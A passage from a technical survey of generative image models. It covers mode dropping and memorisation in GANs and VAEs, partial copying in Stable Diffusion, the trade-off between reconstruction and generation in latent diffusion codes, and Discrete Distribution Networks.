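G is the generator, z is a random code, x is a training image, E is an average, and D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an image is real. Only the second average depends on the generator, and it contains no training images. An unrealistic output immediately worsens the generator's loss. A photograph the generator cannot produce affects the loss only indirectly, if the discriminator learns that pictures of that kind are unusually likely to be real.

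*On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) discusses two likely causes of mode dropping, the failure to produce some of the kinds of image in the data. One is that GAN training can act like minimising the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(q/p) over generated images, where q is the generator's probability for an image and p is the data's. If the data contain ten equally common kinds of image and the generator produces nine of them equally often, q is 1/9 and p is 1/10 for each of the nine, so the divergence is log(10/9), or about 0.11. If the generator produces even a few images of a kind that never occurs in the data, p is zero for those images and the divergence is infinite.

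The other likely cause is the limited size of the discriminator. *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (Arora and Zhang, 2017) summarises the theory. With a discriminator of size n, training can come within ε of its optimum even when the generator produces only on the order of n log n / ε² different images, none of which need be copies of training images.

An unlimited discriminator, by contrast, could distinguish any new image from the finite training set, so the generator could fool it only by copying. Nagarajan, Raffel and Goodfellow (2018), in *Theoretical Insights into Memorization in GANs*, argue that copying is nevertheless hard to learn, because training draws new random codes at every step. To memorise, a generator must return a training image for almost any code, including codes it has never processed. They tested this by training on seven data points with fixed lists of codes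 of different lengths. With about 50,000 codes on the list, new codes also produced only the seven points. With shorter lists, the outputs for new codes spread around and between the points. At the same ratio, memorising 50,000 images would take over 300 million codes.

### Faces that a GAN cannot reconstruct

Webster and colleagues ran latent recovery on three GANs trained on 26,000 CelebA-HQ faces: DCGAN, Mescheder and colleagues' residual network, and Progressive GAN, which begins training on small images and adds layers for larger ones.

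| Generator | Training error | Validation error | Gap | p-value | Error on its own images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | 0.0495 | 0.0504 | 1.8% | 0.94 | 0.0037 |
| Mescheder network | 0.0340 | 0.0343 | 0.7% | 0.46 | 0.0177 |
| Progressive GAN | 0.0331 | 0.0339 | 2.2% | 0.22 | 0.0178 |
| GLO, for comparison | 0.0043 | 0.0044 | 3.7% | 0.21 | 0.0004 |

None of the three shows detectable memorisation. Webster and colleagues also checked whether Progressive GAN had stored parts of faces by restricting the comparison to the eyes (p = 0.05) or the mouth (p = 0.69), and again detected no memorisation.

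The GANs' validation errors are about eight to eleven times GLO's. DCGAN's result is the easiest to interpret, because the search reproduces DCGAN's own images well and GLO uses the same kind of generator. For the other two GANs, the error on their own images is about half the error on real faces, so an imperfect search may explain a good part of the error on real faces.

Sharpness also puts a GAN at a disadvantage against a model that blurs, because misplaced texture has twice the squared error of missing texture. But an elevenfold difference is hard to explain this way unless GLO reproduces much of the texture correctly.

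The reconstructions also differ from their targets in identity as well as texture. Webster and colleagues used a Progressive GAN that outputs 1,024 by 1,024 pixels to fill in masked parts of face images and to enlarge very small ones. The pose was right, but the person's identity changed, even when the photograph was in the training set. The generator seems to have learned what faces look like in general, but many real faces, including some it trained on, have no close counterpart among its outputs.

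DCGAN's results on CIFAR-10 are more extreme. The search reproduced the generator's own pictures with an error of 0.0013, but the error was 0.229 on training photographs and 0.228 on validation photographs. Because the search works so well on generated pictures, the generator probably cannot produce most of the photographs.

### Bedrooms and the Eiffel Tower

Latent recovery is less informative about scenes. The search never recovered the bedroom images that the Progressive GAN itself had generated. Webster and colleagues suspect that such generators have more complicated latent spaces, with many places where a search can get stuck. They write that the search could recover DCGAN's own LSUN images, but this conflicts with the error of 0.0703 in their table. The absence of a reconstruction gap for bedrooms could be informative only if that entry is a mistake.

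Their results for LSUN towers raise a different problem. DCGAN had a gap of only 1.4% on towers, and the table has no entry for the Mescheder network. When they trained the Mescheder network on towers, the Eiffel Tower was clearly recognisable in its images. A train-test gap would probably not reveal this kind of memorisation, because a landmark or a famous face can appear in thousands of photographs across both the training and validation sets.

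### Objects that disappear

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, looked for missing content directly. They ran a segmentation network, which labels each pixel with one of 336 kinds of object, on 10,000 real and 10,000 generated scenes. They compared the pixel counts for each kind of object using the FID formula, with these counts in place of Inception features.

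For LSUN bedrooms, this distance was 428.4 for WGAN-GP, an older GAN, 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for the newer StyleGAN. Two random samples of real bedrooms were 5.57 apart. WGAN-GP generated too few beds, curtains and cushions. StyleGAN matched the real frequencies of those objects but still generated too few doors, wardrobes and people.

To find out what happens to a missing object in a particular photograph, Bau and colleagues needed to reconstruct real scenes, and the search for codes failed for them too. It had worked on DCGAN's five layers, but not on a Progressive GAN with 15. They therefore searched for the features inside the network instead:

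1. Train an encoder, one layer at a time, to estimate the code for a photograph.
2. Run the generator's early layers on that code to get a first guess at the features.
3. Adjust the features to bring the final picture closer to the photograph, with a penalty on large adjustments.

Every image the generator makes passes through its later layers, so it cannot produce anything those layers cannot produce. The method reproduced the generator's own images almost perfectly, which suggests that large errors on real photographs come from the generator. This is not proof, because the penalty keeps the search close to its first guess and the right features might lie further away.

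The generator drew scenes as if the missing objects had never been there, rather than blurring or distorting them. It left out large human figures and the parallel lines of a fence. It sometimes replaced unfamiliar content with something familiar. The bedroom generator, for example, turned a dining table with a white tablecloth into something like a bed with a white sheet. Bau and colleagues showed reconstructions of both training and held-out photographs but did not measure a gap between them. The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) still draws on this analysis and lists people, fences and architectural details as systematically absent from generated scenes.

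Rarity does not fully explain the omissions. Bau and colleagues point out that their church generator left out people even though people take up more of the real photographs than fountains do. People may be harder to draw convincingly because they vary so much in pose and clothing, and a generator that leaves them out does not risk drawing them badly.

Researchers describe this pattern as high precision with low recall. Precision is a generator's ability to produce plausible images, and recall is its ability to cover the full diversity of the data. *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* notes that a model can easily reach high precision by using all its capacity on a few modes. A church generator that never drew people could have perfect precision, but it would have lower recall. High recovery errors on real images suggest low recall, provided that the search works.

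### Estimating the number of different images

A generator with low recall may also produce duplicates. Arora and Zhang used the birthday paradox to estimate how many different images a GAN can produce. In a group of 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is about even, although there are 365 possible birthdays. Similarly, if a generator produces N different images equally often, a batch of about 1.18√N images has an even chance of containing a duplicate.

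In their test, a program picks out the 20 most similar pairs of images in a batch, and a person checks whether any are duplicates. If batches of s images contain duplicates at least half the time, they estimate that the generator produces at most about s² different images.

When DCGAN was trained on CelebA, batches of about 400 generated faces contained duplicates half the time. This implies that it could produce fewer than 160,000 different faces, while the training set has over 200,000 photographs. Solving the birthday formula exactly gives about 115,000. Batches of 640 contained duplicates 90% of the time, which gives about 89,000, so the two measurements agree fairly well. With ALI, a type of GAN that also trains an encoder, duplicates were this common only in batches of 1,000, which implies up to a million different faces. The duplicates were not copies of training photographs, so DCGAN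 repeated faces without memorising the training set.

The results on CIFAR-10 varied widely by category. A model called Stacked GAN produced a repeat within 50 pictures of cars or frogs, but only within 500 of aeroplanes, birds, deer or ships. The s² rule implies that it could produce about 2,500 different cars, compared with 5,000 in the training set, and about 250,000 different aeroplanes. The test was inconclusive for bedrooms because the most similar pairs were failed images. In one batch of 900, 43 pictures contained the same pattern of noise.

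These estimates are not literal counts. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) notes that the birthday theorem assumes every image is equally likely. A generator that produced one picture 10% of the time would soon repeat itself, no matter how many others it could produce. Arora and Zhang answer that such unevenness would itself be a failure of training.

The estimated number of faces also depends on what counts as a duplicate. *High Diversity Attribute Guided Face Generation with GANs* (2018) used a face-recognition network to find duplicates and estimated 60,000 different faces for a GAN trained on 20,000 images. But face recognition counts two photographs of the same person as duplicates, and CelebA's photographs show only about 11,000 people. If each person appeared equally often, a batch of about 125 real photographs would probably include someone twice, and the same rule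 would estimate under 16,000 faces for the whole dataset.

Adding an encoder does not guarantee diverse output, even though ALI had higher diversity. Arora, Risteski and Zhang (2018) showed in *Do GANs learn the distribution?* that the training objective for this type of GAN also cannot prevent serious mode dropping, or even codes that contain no meaningful information about the image.

### Copying from small training sets

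Webster and colleagues could not train a good GAN on a few hundred images, so their results do not cover the training-set sizes at which GLO memorised most. With so little data, the discriminator tends to overfit and training can break down. In *When do GANs replicate?*, Feng, Guo and colleagues (2022) did train GANs on such small sets, using BigGAN and StyleGAN2, which are larger and more recent designs, with the standard training procedures.

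Their training sets ranged from 200 to 8,000 CelebA faces, from 200 to 30,000 LSUN bedrooms and from 1,000 to 8,189 flower photographs. They generated 1,024 images from each trained model and counted those within a fixed pixel distance of a training image. They set this distance to the loosest threshold that agreed with human judgements of copying.

The GANs copied heavily from small training sets and less as the sets grew. The supplement to the conference version, *When does GAN replicate?* (2021), reports that 90% of BigGAN's images and 63% of StyleGAN2's were copies when the models were trained on 1,000 flower images, using a slightly looser threshold for what counts as a copy.

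Feng and colleagues relate copying to the training set's intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many independent ways its images vary. The estimate was about 12 for 200 faces, 23 for 8,000 faces and 22 for 1,000 flowers. The share of copies fell exponentially as intrinsic dimension rose. They say it also falls exponentially with training-set size, but under their formula this fall is a power law, because intrinsic dimension grows with the logarithm of the number of images.

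They also asked people to rate the generated images. In three of the six combinations of model and dataset, ratings were high while the GAN was copying, dropped as copying declined, and recovered with more data. The other three showed only part of this pattern. A training set of intermediate size is too large for the GAN to copy well but too small for it to learn the general structure of the images.

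Feng and colleagues challenge the view that normally trained GANs do not memorise. Their results refute it as a general claim but are compatible with Webster's measurements on faces, which come from a training set more than three times as large as Feng's largest. In Feng's experiments, BigGAN's copying was already close to zero on the larger subsets of faces and bedrooms.

The results for MNIST are harder to reconcile. Feng and colleagues report in their supplement that both GANs copied digits even from the full dataset, whereas DCGAN in Webster's test reconstructed unseen digits slightly better than training digits. Both the models and the tests differ, and Feng and colleagues did not compare their generated images with held-out ones. Handwritten digits are so alike that a new one may, by chance, be close enough to some training digit to count as a copy.

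A small training set does not always lead to copying. In *Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020), GANs trained on fewer points drawn from three Gaussian clusters produced outputs further from the training points. However, Bai, Lin and colleagues inspected the code of the 1,000 best models in a large image-generation competition and concluded in *On Training Sample Memorization* (2021) that unintentional memorisation is a serious and common problem in popular generative models.

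### Sharp images with the wrong fine detail

A GAN's images can look sharp but have unrealistic high frequencies. Schwarz and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the shape of each image's power spectrum in the top quarter of the frequency range. It distinguished StyleGAN2's faces from real photographs in FFHQ, a high-resolution face collection, with 99% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Adding a second discriminator that examined the power spectrum lowered the accuracy only to 94%. On photographs of dogs, the same addition lowered it from 92% to 66% but worsened FID from 7.4 to 12.1.

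To test whether the discriminator was causing the errors, Schwarz and colleagues removed the generator. They then used the discriminator's training signal to adjust the pixels of ten images directly, to make them match ten real ones. On artificial images with two equally strong frequency bands, the high band improved about as fast as the low one. Weak frequencies stayed inaccurate, as in the generator experiment.

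The discriminator's design also mattered. Most discriminators shrink the picture as it passes through their layers, and every shrinking method that Schwarz and colleagues tried left errors in the adjustable images. On CelebA, these discriminators reached peak signal-to-noise ratios of 24.2 to 25.5, compared with 28.1 for a network that did not shrink the picture.

In *Spatial Frequency Bias in Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, Khayatkhoei and Elgammal put most of the blame on the generator. They reversed the sign of alternate pixels in a chequerboard pattern, which swaps an image's low and high frequencies without losing any information. A model with no preference between frequencies should learn the altered images equally well. On faces, StyleGAN2's FID rose from 6.1 to 344 and WGAN-GP's from 21 to 329. Progressive GAN's rose only from 8.7 to 23, so the size of the effect depends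 heavily on the design. (They reversed the swap before computing FID, so the scores are comparable.)

They then modified the generator to build an ordinary low-frequency picture and shift it to high frequencies at the end. This lowered StyleGAN2's FID on the altered faces to 7.2, so its discriminator could guide a suitable generator to the right high frequencies.

These findings are compatible, because the chequerboard operation makes high frequencies strong, while in ordinary photographs they are weak. A discriminator may guide the generator well on strong high frequencies and poorly on weak ones, and the generator may also have its own bias.

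Li, Xia and colleagues (2021) found in *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* that discriminators rely too much on high frequencies as a shortcut for spotting generated images, which distracts the generator from learning the coarse content. Filtering high frequencies out of both real and generated images before they reached the discriminator improved one GAN's FID on CelebA by 42.5%. So a discriminator can react strongly to faulty fine detail without giving the generator a useful signal for correcting it.

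### Capacity or architecture

Khayatkhoei and Elgammal trace the frequency bias to the small filters in convolutional networks. A filter three pixels wide has only nine adjustable numbers per input channel, so it cannot control every frequency in a large picture independently. For a filter k pixels wide in a layer that is d pixels wide, they derive the correlation between its responses at two diagonally adjacent frequencies:

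sin²(πk/d) / (k² sin²(π/d)).

With k = 3, this is 0.11 in a layer 4 pixels wide, 0.65 at 8 pixels and 0.998 at 128. Fine detail comes mainly from the last and largest layers, where the filters are least able to treat neighbouring frequencies differently.

A wider or deeper network has more capacity for high frequencies, but also more for low ones, so the bias remains. Khayatkhoei and Elgammal tested this by adding several small generators to a GAN and shifting the output of each to a different frequency, which improved the fine detail. Adding the same number of generators without the shift did not bring the same improvement, which suggests that the network's arrangement matters more here than its size.

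The comparison between DCGAN and GLO is evidence against a shortage of weight capacity in the generator as the cause of missing content. GLO trains the same kind of network to cover every image, and the network then reconstructs unseen faces with far lower error. But its samples are less realistic, and a generator might need more capacity to achieve both coverage and sharpness.

The discriminator's capacity seems to affect how varied the generated images are. Arora and Zhang trained DCGANs with discriminators of eight sizes, keeping the other settings the same. The estimated number of different faces grew roughly in proportion to the discriminator's size, then levelled off. They call this a crude first test, but the result agrees with the theory that a small discriminator cannot detect missing variety.

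Randomness in training may be another cause of missing content. *Empirical Analysis of Overfitting and Mode Drop in GAN Training* (2020) reports that GANs can overfit, and drop almost no modes, when training contains no randomness. Neither limited capacity nor the adversarial loss stopped those generators from covering their training data. In ordinary training, with new random codes at every step, the same loss produces less memorisation and more missing content.

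## Variational autoencoders: blur on average, memorisation of single images

Unlike a GAN, a variational autoencoder (VAE) is trained to reconstruct every training image, and its loss also penalises the amount of information in the code. This penalty explains much of the blur in VAE images. It doesn't apply to the weights, which can still store a good deal of information about individual images.

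### How a dearer code removes fine detail

For a training image x, a VAE minimises

E[−log p(x|z)] + β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

Here q(z|x) is the distribution of codes z that the encoder assigns to x, and p(z) is the distribution from which random codes are drawn, usually a standard Gaussian. The first term is the reconstruction error, averaged over codes drawn from q(z|x). If the decoder models x as an image g(z) plus Gaussian noise of variance s², the error for each code is ‖x − g(z)‖²/(2s²) plus a constant. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between q(z|x) and p(z). Its average over the training images is an upper bound on how much information the codes carry about them, and β sets how heavily the loss penalises that information. When β is 1, the negative of the loss is a lower bound on log p(x), the log-probability that the whole model assigns to the image.

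*Beyond Vanilla Variational Autoencoders* (2023) derives the loss of a VAE whose encoder and decoder are both linear. The loss splits into separate parts for independent directions of variation, such as the three frequency bands in the earlier toy example. Apart from constant factors, a direction with variance θ² contributes

h(ω) = (c²θ²/s²) / (ω² + βc²) + log(ω² + βc²),

where ω is the strength of the decoder's response to that part of the code and c is a constant. Setting the derivative to zero gives ω² = c²(θ²/s² − β), which is positive only if θ² is greater than βs². For a direction with less variance the best ω is zero, so the decoder ignores it.

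Each direction that the model keeps has a squared error of βs² and takes ½ log₂(θ²/βs²) bits. This is the rate-distortion formula again, with βs² in place of D. The toy images have variances of 16, 4 and 1 in the coarse, middle and fine bands. If s² is 1, a β of ¼ gives these bands 3, 2 and 1 bits. At β = 1 the fine band gets no bits, at β = 4 only the coarse band still gets any, and at β = 16 the decoder returns the average image whatever the code. In photographs the high-frequency waves are the weakest, so the model drops them first as β rises.

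Deeper networks can lose the whole code too. *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) reports an experiment with eight numbers per code in which the KL term fell as β rose and reached zero at a β of about 22. The penalty may not be the only cause of such collapses. *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (2019) suggests that the likelihood itself often favours ignoring parts of the code.

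Lowering β reduces the blur, but *How to train your VAE* (2023) warns that each image's cloud of codes then shrinks towards a single point and the model behaves much like a plain autoencoder. Random codes become more likely to land between the clouds, where the decoder has not been trained.

### A memorisation score for each image

To find out how much a model depends on each training image, van den Burg and Williams (2021), in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, compared the image's probability with and without it in the training set D:

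Mᵢ = log P(xᵢ | D) − log P(xᵢ | D without xᵢ).

P is the probability averaged over repeated training runs. A score of 0 means that including the image makes no difference to its probability. A score of 10 means that including it makes the image e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as probable.

The exact score would require new training runs for every image left out, so they estimated it by cross-validation.

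1. Divide the training set at random into ten equal parts.
2. Train ten VAEs, each on a different nine of the parts, and compute the log-probability of every image under every model.
3. Repeat this with nine more random divisions, which makes 100 models. Each image was in the training data of 90 of them and absent from that of the other 10.
4. Average the image's probability over the 90 models and over the 10, and subtract the logarithm of the second average from that of the first.

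A VAE does not provide log p(x) directly, so Van den Burg and Williams estimated it from 128 or 256 codes drawn from the encoder's distribution for the image. This could inflate the scores, because the encoder may work less well on unseen images, as in the earlier tests of autoencoders on faces. Averaging probabilities across models could also inflate them, because the model that gives the image the highest probability dominates the average, and a group of 90 models is more likely than a group of 10 to include one that gives it a very high probability. Small positive scores are therefore weak evidence of memorisation.

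They trained on three datasets, with all images at 32 by 32 pixels:

| Dataset | Numbers in the code | Median score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, learning rate 0.001 | 16 | 4.4 | about 200 |
| MNIST, learning rate 0.0001 | 16 | 3.5 | about 80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 64 | 97 | about 900 |
| CelebA | 32 | about 60 | about 6,500 |

Each memorisation score is a sum over all of an image's pixels, so the CIFAR-10 median of 97 is only about 0.03 for each of the image's 3,072 colour values. Van den Burg and Williams caution against comparing scores between datasets and do not settle what counts as a high score.

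Some of the highest-scoring images looked odd, but others looked much like images with low scores. Not all of the highest-scoring images had a low probability under the model. On CelebA, improbable faces had high scores more often, but more than half of the top 5% of scores belonged to faces whose log-probability was within the central 90% of values. One MNIST digit was an extreme outlier when left out of training, with a log-probability of about −178, but including it raised this to −97, which is about average for examples of that digit.

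The score can miss memorisation of duplicated images. If a photograph appears twice in the training set, removing one copy leaves the other, so both may have low scores even if the weights store the picture exactly. Van den Burg and Williams deliberately excluded this kind of memorisation, but they happened to recognise repeated CIFAR-10 training pictures among the published samples of two diffusion models.

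### Ten memorised images in a thousand

The average memorisation score over all images is roughly the ordinary train-test gap, measured in log-probability instead of squared error. A few high scores may hardly affect this average.

On MNIST with the higher learning rate, the training and test losses eventually drew apart, but the highest memorisation scores were already large before they did. The scores then rose more slowly as training went on. With the lower learning rate no gap appeared in the loss curves at all, yet one image still reached a score of about 80. Stopping the training as soon as a gap appears would therefore not prevent all memorisation. (The median score of 3.5 in that run could mean that there was a small gap, too small to notice on the curves, or it could come from the inflation described above.)

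Suppose 1,000 images each have a log-probability of −97 when they are in the training set. When they are left out, it stays at −97 for 990 of them but drops to −177 for the other ten.

| | 990 images | 10 images | Median of all | Mean of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability when included | −97 | −97 | −97 | −97 |
| Log-probability when left out | −97 | −177 | −97 | −97.8 |
| Memorisation score | 0 | 80 | 0 | 0.8 |

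The median doesn't change and the mean changes by less than 1%, but training on any one of the ten images makes that image more than 10³⁴ times as probable.

If recovery errors followed the same pattern, the gap in the median recovery error would also be zero. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic would be only one percentage point, but with 1,000 images in each set, it must be about seven points to give a p-value below 1%. Even the 95th percentile of the memorisation scores is 0 in this example. Van den Burg and Williams also tracked the 99.9th percentile, which would reveal the ten images.

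### Why blurry samples prove little

A blurry picture can still depend on one particular photograph, but this is hard to notice because people usually spot copied images by recognising them. In the toy example, a single bit about the coarse band lowers the error on an image from 21 to 9. If the weights supply that bit for a training image but not for an unseen one, the model has memorised something about the training image, perhaps the pose or the background colours, without storing any fine detail.

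As with GLO, random samples may miss what the model has memorised. Van den Burg and Williams compared their memorisation scores with a nearest-neighbour test, which checks whether a training image is closer to some generated image than to any validation image. They found no strong relation between the two.

A high score does not prove that the model can output a copy, either. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the decoder predicted both a colour and a noise variance for each pixel. The model can therefore assign an image a higher probability by learning better variances for its pixels, even if the colours it predicts stay the same.

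Differential privacy is one way to limit the score. It guarantees that adding or removing any one training image changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. Van den Burg and Williams show that training with this guarantee keeps every leave-one-out score at or below ε. They also suggest giving the model a separate component for outliers, so that unusual images remain improbable even when they are in the training set.

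### Copying only part of an image

Averaging over the pixels of a single image can hide memorisation too. If a generator copies only an object that covers a tenth of the image, the squared error over the whole image is only about a tenth lower than if it had copied nothing, assuming the error would otherwise be evenly spread.

Di, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models*, looked for such partial copies in Stable Diffusion 1.4, a widely used text-to-image model. They used a segmentation network to separate the foreground from the background in each generated and training image. They then used a structural similarity score to compare the whole images, the foregrounds and the backgrounds, in that order. The first score above the threshold determined whether the generated image counted as a full, foreground or background copy.

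Researchers took 500 prompts that earlier work had linked to memorised images and generated five images for each. A single prompt often produced copies of several training images. When they generated 20 images per prompt, the outputs for one prompt matched as many as 17 different training images. Many of the matched training images belonged to groups of similar pictures, such as a flooring company's product photographs. Comparing outputs only with the training image paired with the prompt would therefore miss many copies.

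Di and colleagues then tested methods for removing memorised images from the weights, such as switching off the responsible neurons or pruning 1% of them. Most of the methods eliminated over 90% of full copies and most background copies, but foreground copies persisted. Foreground copies are often more serious because they may reproduce a protected character or an identifiable object. Their own method, which switches off neurons for a cluster of related prompts at once, scored slightly better on their scale of removal (0.83 against 0.79 for the best alternative), but one measure of image quality fell from 4.02 to 3.52.

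These results do not show how common partial copying is in normal use, because the prompts were chosen for their connection with memorised images. The comparison also covered only 498 training images, so it would have missed copies of any others. The same prompts produced little copying in Stable Diffusion 3, but Di and colleagues acknowledge that the newer model may have memorised images linked to other prompts.

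Copying can limit diversity and even override the prompt. In the longer version of the study, Di and colleagues give an example in which a prompt for a foyer painted white produced blue or green walls.

### Larger codes and harder generation in latent diffusion

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, so it contains an autoencoder. The encoder compresses each training image into a grid of numbers, a diffusion model learns to generate such grids, and the decoder turns a generated grid into a picture. The autoencoder is usually a VAE with an added adversarial loss for sharpness. A larger grid keeps more detail, but the diffusion model then has to learn to generate the extra numbers.

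Yao, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Reconstruction vs. Generation*, measured this conflict on ImageNet pictures of 256 by 256 pixels. Their codes had 16 by 16 positions with 16, 32 or 64 numbers at each, which gives 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 numbers per image. For each kind of code, they trained two diffusion models for 80 passes each through the data, one with about 0.1 billion parameters and one with about 0.7 billion.

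As a remedy, they also tested an extra loss that aligns the autoencoder's codes during training with the features of DINOv2, a network that learned to represent images from a large unlabelled collection. One part of this loss penalises positions where the code vector and the corresponding DINOv2 features (after a linear projection) have a cosine similarity below 0.5. The other part encourages two patches of a picture to have similar codes if DINOv2 represents them similarly.

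| Numbers per position | Aligned with DINOv2 | Peak signal-to-noise ratio of reconstructions | FID, small diffusion model | FID, large diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | No | 24.76 | 21.20 | 8.80 |
| 16 | Yes | 24.27 | 19.25 | 8.49 |
| 32 | No | 26.75 | 31.90 | 11.20 |
| 32 | Yes | 25.81 | 19.93 | 8.40 |
| 64 | No | 28.57 | 45.81 | 16.51 |
| 64 | Yes | 28.34 | 29.86 | 13.24 |

Without alignment, going from 16 to 64 numbers per position improved reconstruction by 3.8 points but more than doubled the small model's FID. The large model did better with every code, but its FID still nearly doubled. Yao and colleagues tried even larger diffusion models with the 16- and 32-number codes. The gap in image quality between the two codes narrowed as the models grew, but at 1.6 billion parameters the longer code still gave worse images. Since training time was limited, we can't tell from these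 results whether the models had too little weight capacity for the longer codes or were just slow to learn them.

Alignment removes almost all of the conflict at 32 numbers per position. The longer code then worsens the small model's FID by only 0.7 points, instead of 10.7, and the large model does slightly better with it. But alignment also lowers the reconstruction score by 0.9, nearly half of what doubling the code had gained. At 64 numbers, alignment barely affects reconstruction, but much of the conflict remains. FID is 10.6 points worse than with the aligned 16-number code for the small model, and 4.8 points worse for the large one.

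The benefit of alignment seems reliable. The full system reached an FID of 2.11 after 64 passes through the data, using guidance, a sampling technique that makes images match their category more closely. *Diffusable Latents from Structure-Agnostic Distillation* (2026) reproduced that figure by retraining the autoencoder from the released code. The conflict at 64 numbers also appears in a rival method, *AlignTok* (2025), which could match the reconstruction quality of Yao's aligned autoencoder at that size only by relaxing its own alignment and adjusting its training, with slightly worse generation.

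Researchers still disagree about why longer codes are harder to generate. Yao and colleagues suggest that longer codes are distributed less evenly, with dense clumps, and that alignment spreads them out. But evenness can't be the whole explanation, because by one of their two measures the aligned 64-number codes are slightly more even than the aligned 32-number codes, and the images generated from them are still worse. Black Forest Labs, a developer of image generators, suggests that codes based on meaning may be easier to learn because the diffusion model needs to capture fewer low-level details.

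In *Making Reconstruction FID Predictive of Diffusion Generation FID*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models on the codes of each of 13 published autoencoders. Autoencoders whose reconstructions had higher peak signal-to-noise ratios tended to give worse generation, with a correlation of about 0.8. They argue that accurate reconstruction favours codes that are far apart, because the decoder can then easily distinguish between images. However, a diffusion model makes new images partly by interpolating between training codes, and the space between widely separated codes may decode to nonsense.

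To test this, Xu and colleagues took the code of each validation image, found a close neighbour among the training codes, decoded the midpoint between the two and computed the FID of the decoded images. This score correlated with the FID of generated images at 0.82 to 0.92, while Yao's alignment loss, computed for the same autoencoders, correlated at less than 0.2. The comparison covers only 13 autoencoders that differ in many ways, so it does not establish a cause, but it suggests that closeness to DINOv2 is not in itself what matters.

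If the explanation is right, the penalty that blurs a VAE's pictures also helps generation, because it makes the clouds of codes overlap. But too strong a penalty may harm generation. Li, Zhou and colleagues, in *Taming Sampling Perturbations with Variance Expansion Loss for Latent Diffusion Models*, argue that the usual VAE penalty packs codes too tightly, and that good generation also depends on withstanding the small errors that a diffusion model makes. *Rethinking the Reconstruction-Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders* (2026) likewise attributes the conflict between reconstruction and generation mainly to those errors, rather than to excess information in the code. Diffusion training weights errors in every direction equally, while a decoder may tolerate a large error in one direction and be disrupted by a small one in another.

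*KVAE* (2026) concludes from this research that a code must be both informative and easy to model, and that nobody has yet established the exact mechanism linking these properties to image quality. *Unified Latents (UL)* (2026), from Google DeepMind, trains the encoder together with a diffusion model of its codes. This gives developers an upper limit on the number of bits in each code and a few settings for trading reconstruction quality against ease of generation.

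## Discrete Distribution Networks: a counted number of possible outputs

A VAE's code is a list of real numbers, so it is hard to count the different pictures its decoder can make. *Discrete Distribution Networks* (Yang, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) describes a generator that builds every picture from a fixed number of choices among a fixed number of alternatives, so the number of possible outputs is known exactly.

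### How a chain of choices makes a picture

A Discrete Distribution Network (DDN) has L layers, and each layer outputs K complete images. It reconstructs a target image x as follows.

1. The first layer starts from a blank input, x₀ = 0, and produces K images.
2. A sampler measures the squared distance between each of these images and the target, and keeps the nearest one, x₁. The position of x₁ in the list, a number from 1 to K, becomes the first symbol of the latent code.
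3. The second layer receives x₁, along with the network's internal features, and produces K variations on it. The sampler again keeps the nearest.
4. The remaining layers do the same. The last image kept, x_L, is the reconstruction, and the L recorded positions are its code.

The target only guides the choices and never enters the network. If f_l(x_{l−1})[k] is the k-th image from layer l, the choice and the training loss are

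k_l = the k that minimises ‖f_l(x_{l−1})[k] − x‖²,

J = (1/L) Σ_l ‖x_l − x‖², where x_l = f_l(x_{l−1})[k_l].

Only the chosen image counts towards the loss, so training moves it closer to the target and does not correct the other K − 1 outputs. Over many targets, each output settles near the average of the targets for which it is the nearest output. Yang compares the first layer's outputs on MNIST to the averages of K clusters of digits in *How Does the New Generative Model "Discrete Distribution Networks (DDN)" …* (2025). Later layers divide each cluster further. Training only the nearest of several outputs is an older idea, known as multiple choice learning or winner-takes-all training. *How Many Candidates Does a One-Step World Model Need?* (2026) studies it in a world model, a network that predicts what a scene will look like next.

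To make a new image, Yang replaces the guided choice at each layer with a random choice among the K outputs, all equally likely.

The first symbols of the code mostly control low frequencies and the last ones high frequencies. Yang also tested whether the symbols carry meaning by classifying MNIST digits from their codes. The codes form a tree, and the method predicts the most common digit among the labelled training images on the same branch. With 9-bit codes (three choices among eight outputs), it was right 88.0% of the time using all the training labels and 69.0% using only 128. With 60-bit codes (ten choices among 64), accuracy was 86.3% and 52.5%. A few choices are evidently enough to record roughly which digit an image shows. Longer codes describe each digit more precisely but scatter similar digits over more branches, so a few labels cover less of the tree.

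### Bits in the code and room in the weights

For faces of 64 by 64 pixels, Yang set K to 512 and L to 128. This gives 512¹²⁸, or about 10³⁴⁷, possible outputs and a code length of 128 × log₂ 512 = 1,152 bits. An uncompressed colour image of that size takes 98,304 bits, 85 times as many. The code therefore has about one bit for every 11 colour values in the image.

Yang trained the DDN on FFHQ, which has 70,000 faces. Seventeen bits are enough to give each face its own number, and two layers of the DDN offer 262,144 combinations of choices. If the training faces were spread over these combinations at random, about three quarters of the faces would have a unique combination. The other 126 layers could then, in principle, retrieve a stored picture.

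The weights could plausibly hold a compressed version of every training face. The network has 93 million parameters, or about 1,300 for each training face. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the rate Morris and colleagues measured in language models, this comes to about 4,800 bits per face. That is four times the length of the code but only 5% of the size of an uncompressed picture. The true figure for this network could be quite different, and some of the capacity has to go to structure that all faces share.

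Yang points out that a random code is extremely unlikely to match the code of a training image. With 70,000 training codes, the chance is about 1 in 10³⁴². This does not rule out copying, because many codes may produce nearly the same picture when the later choices change only fine detail. Yang also shows generated faces beside the most similar training faces. They look different, but such comparisons are a weak test of memorisation.

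### Split-and-Prune

Because training updates only the nearest output, an output that starts far from all the data may never improve, yet random choice selects it as often as any other. Even a few of these dead outputs would do a lot of damage in a deep network. If 1% of the outputs in each of 128 layers were dead, 72% of random paths would include at least one.

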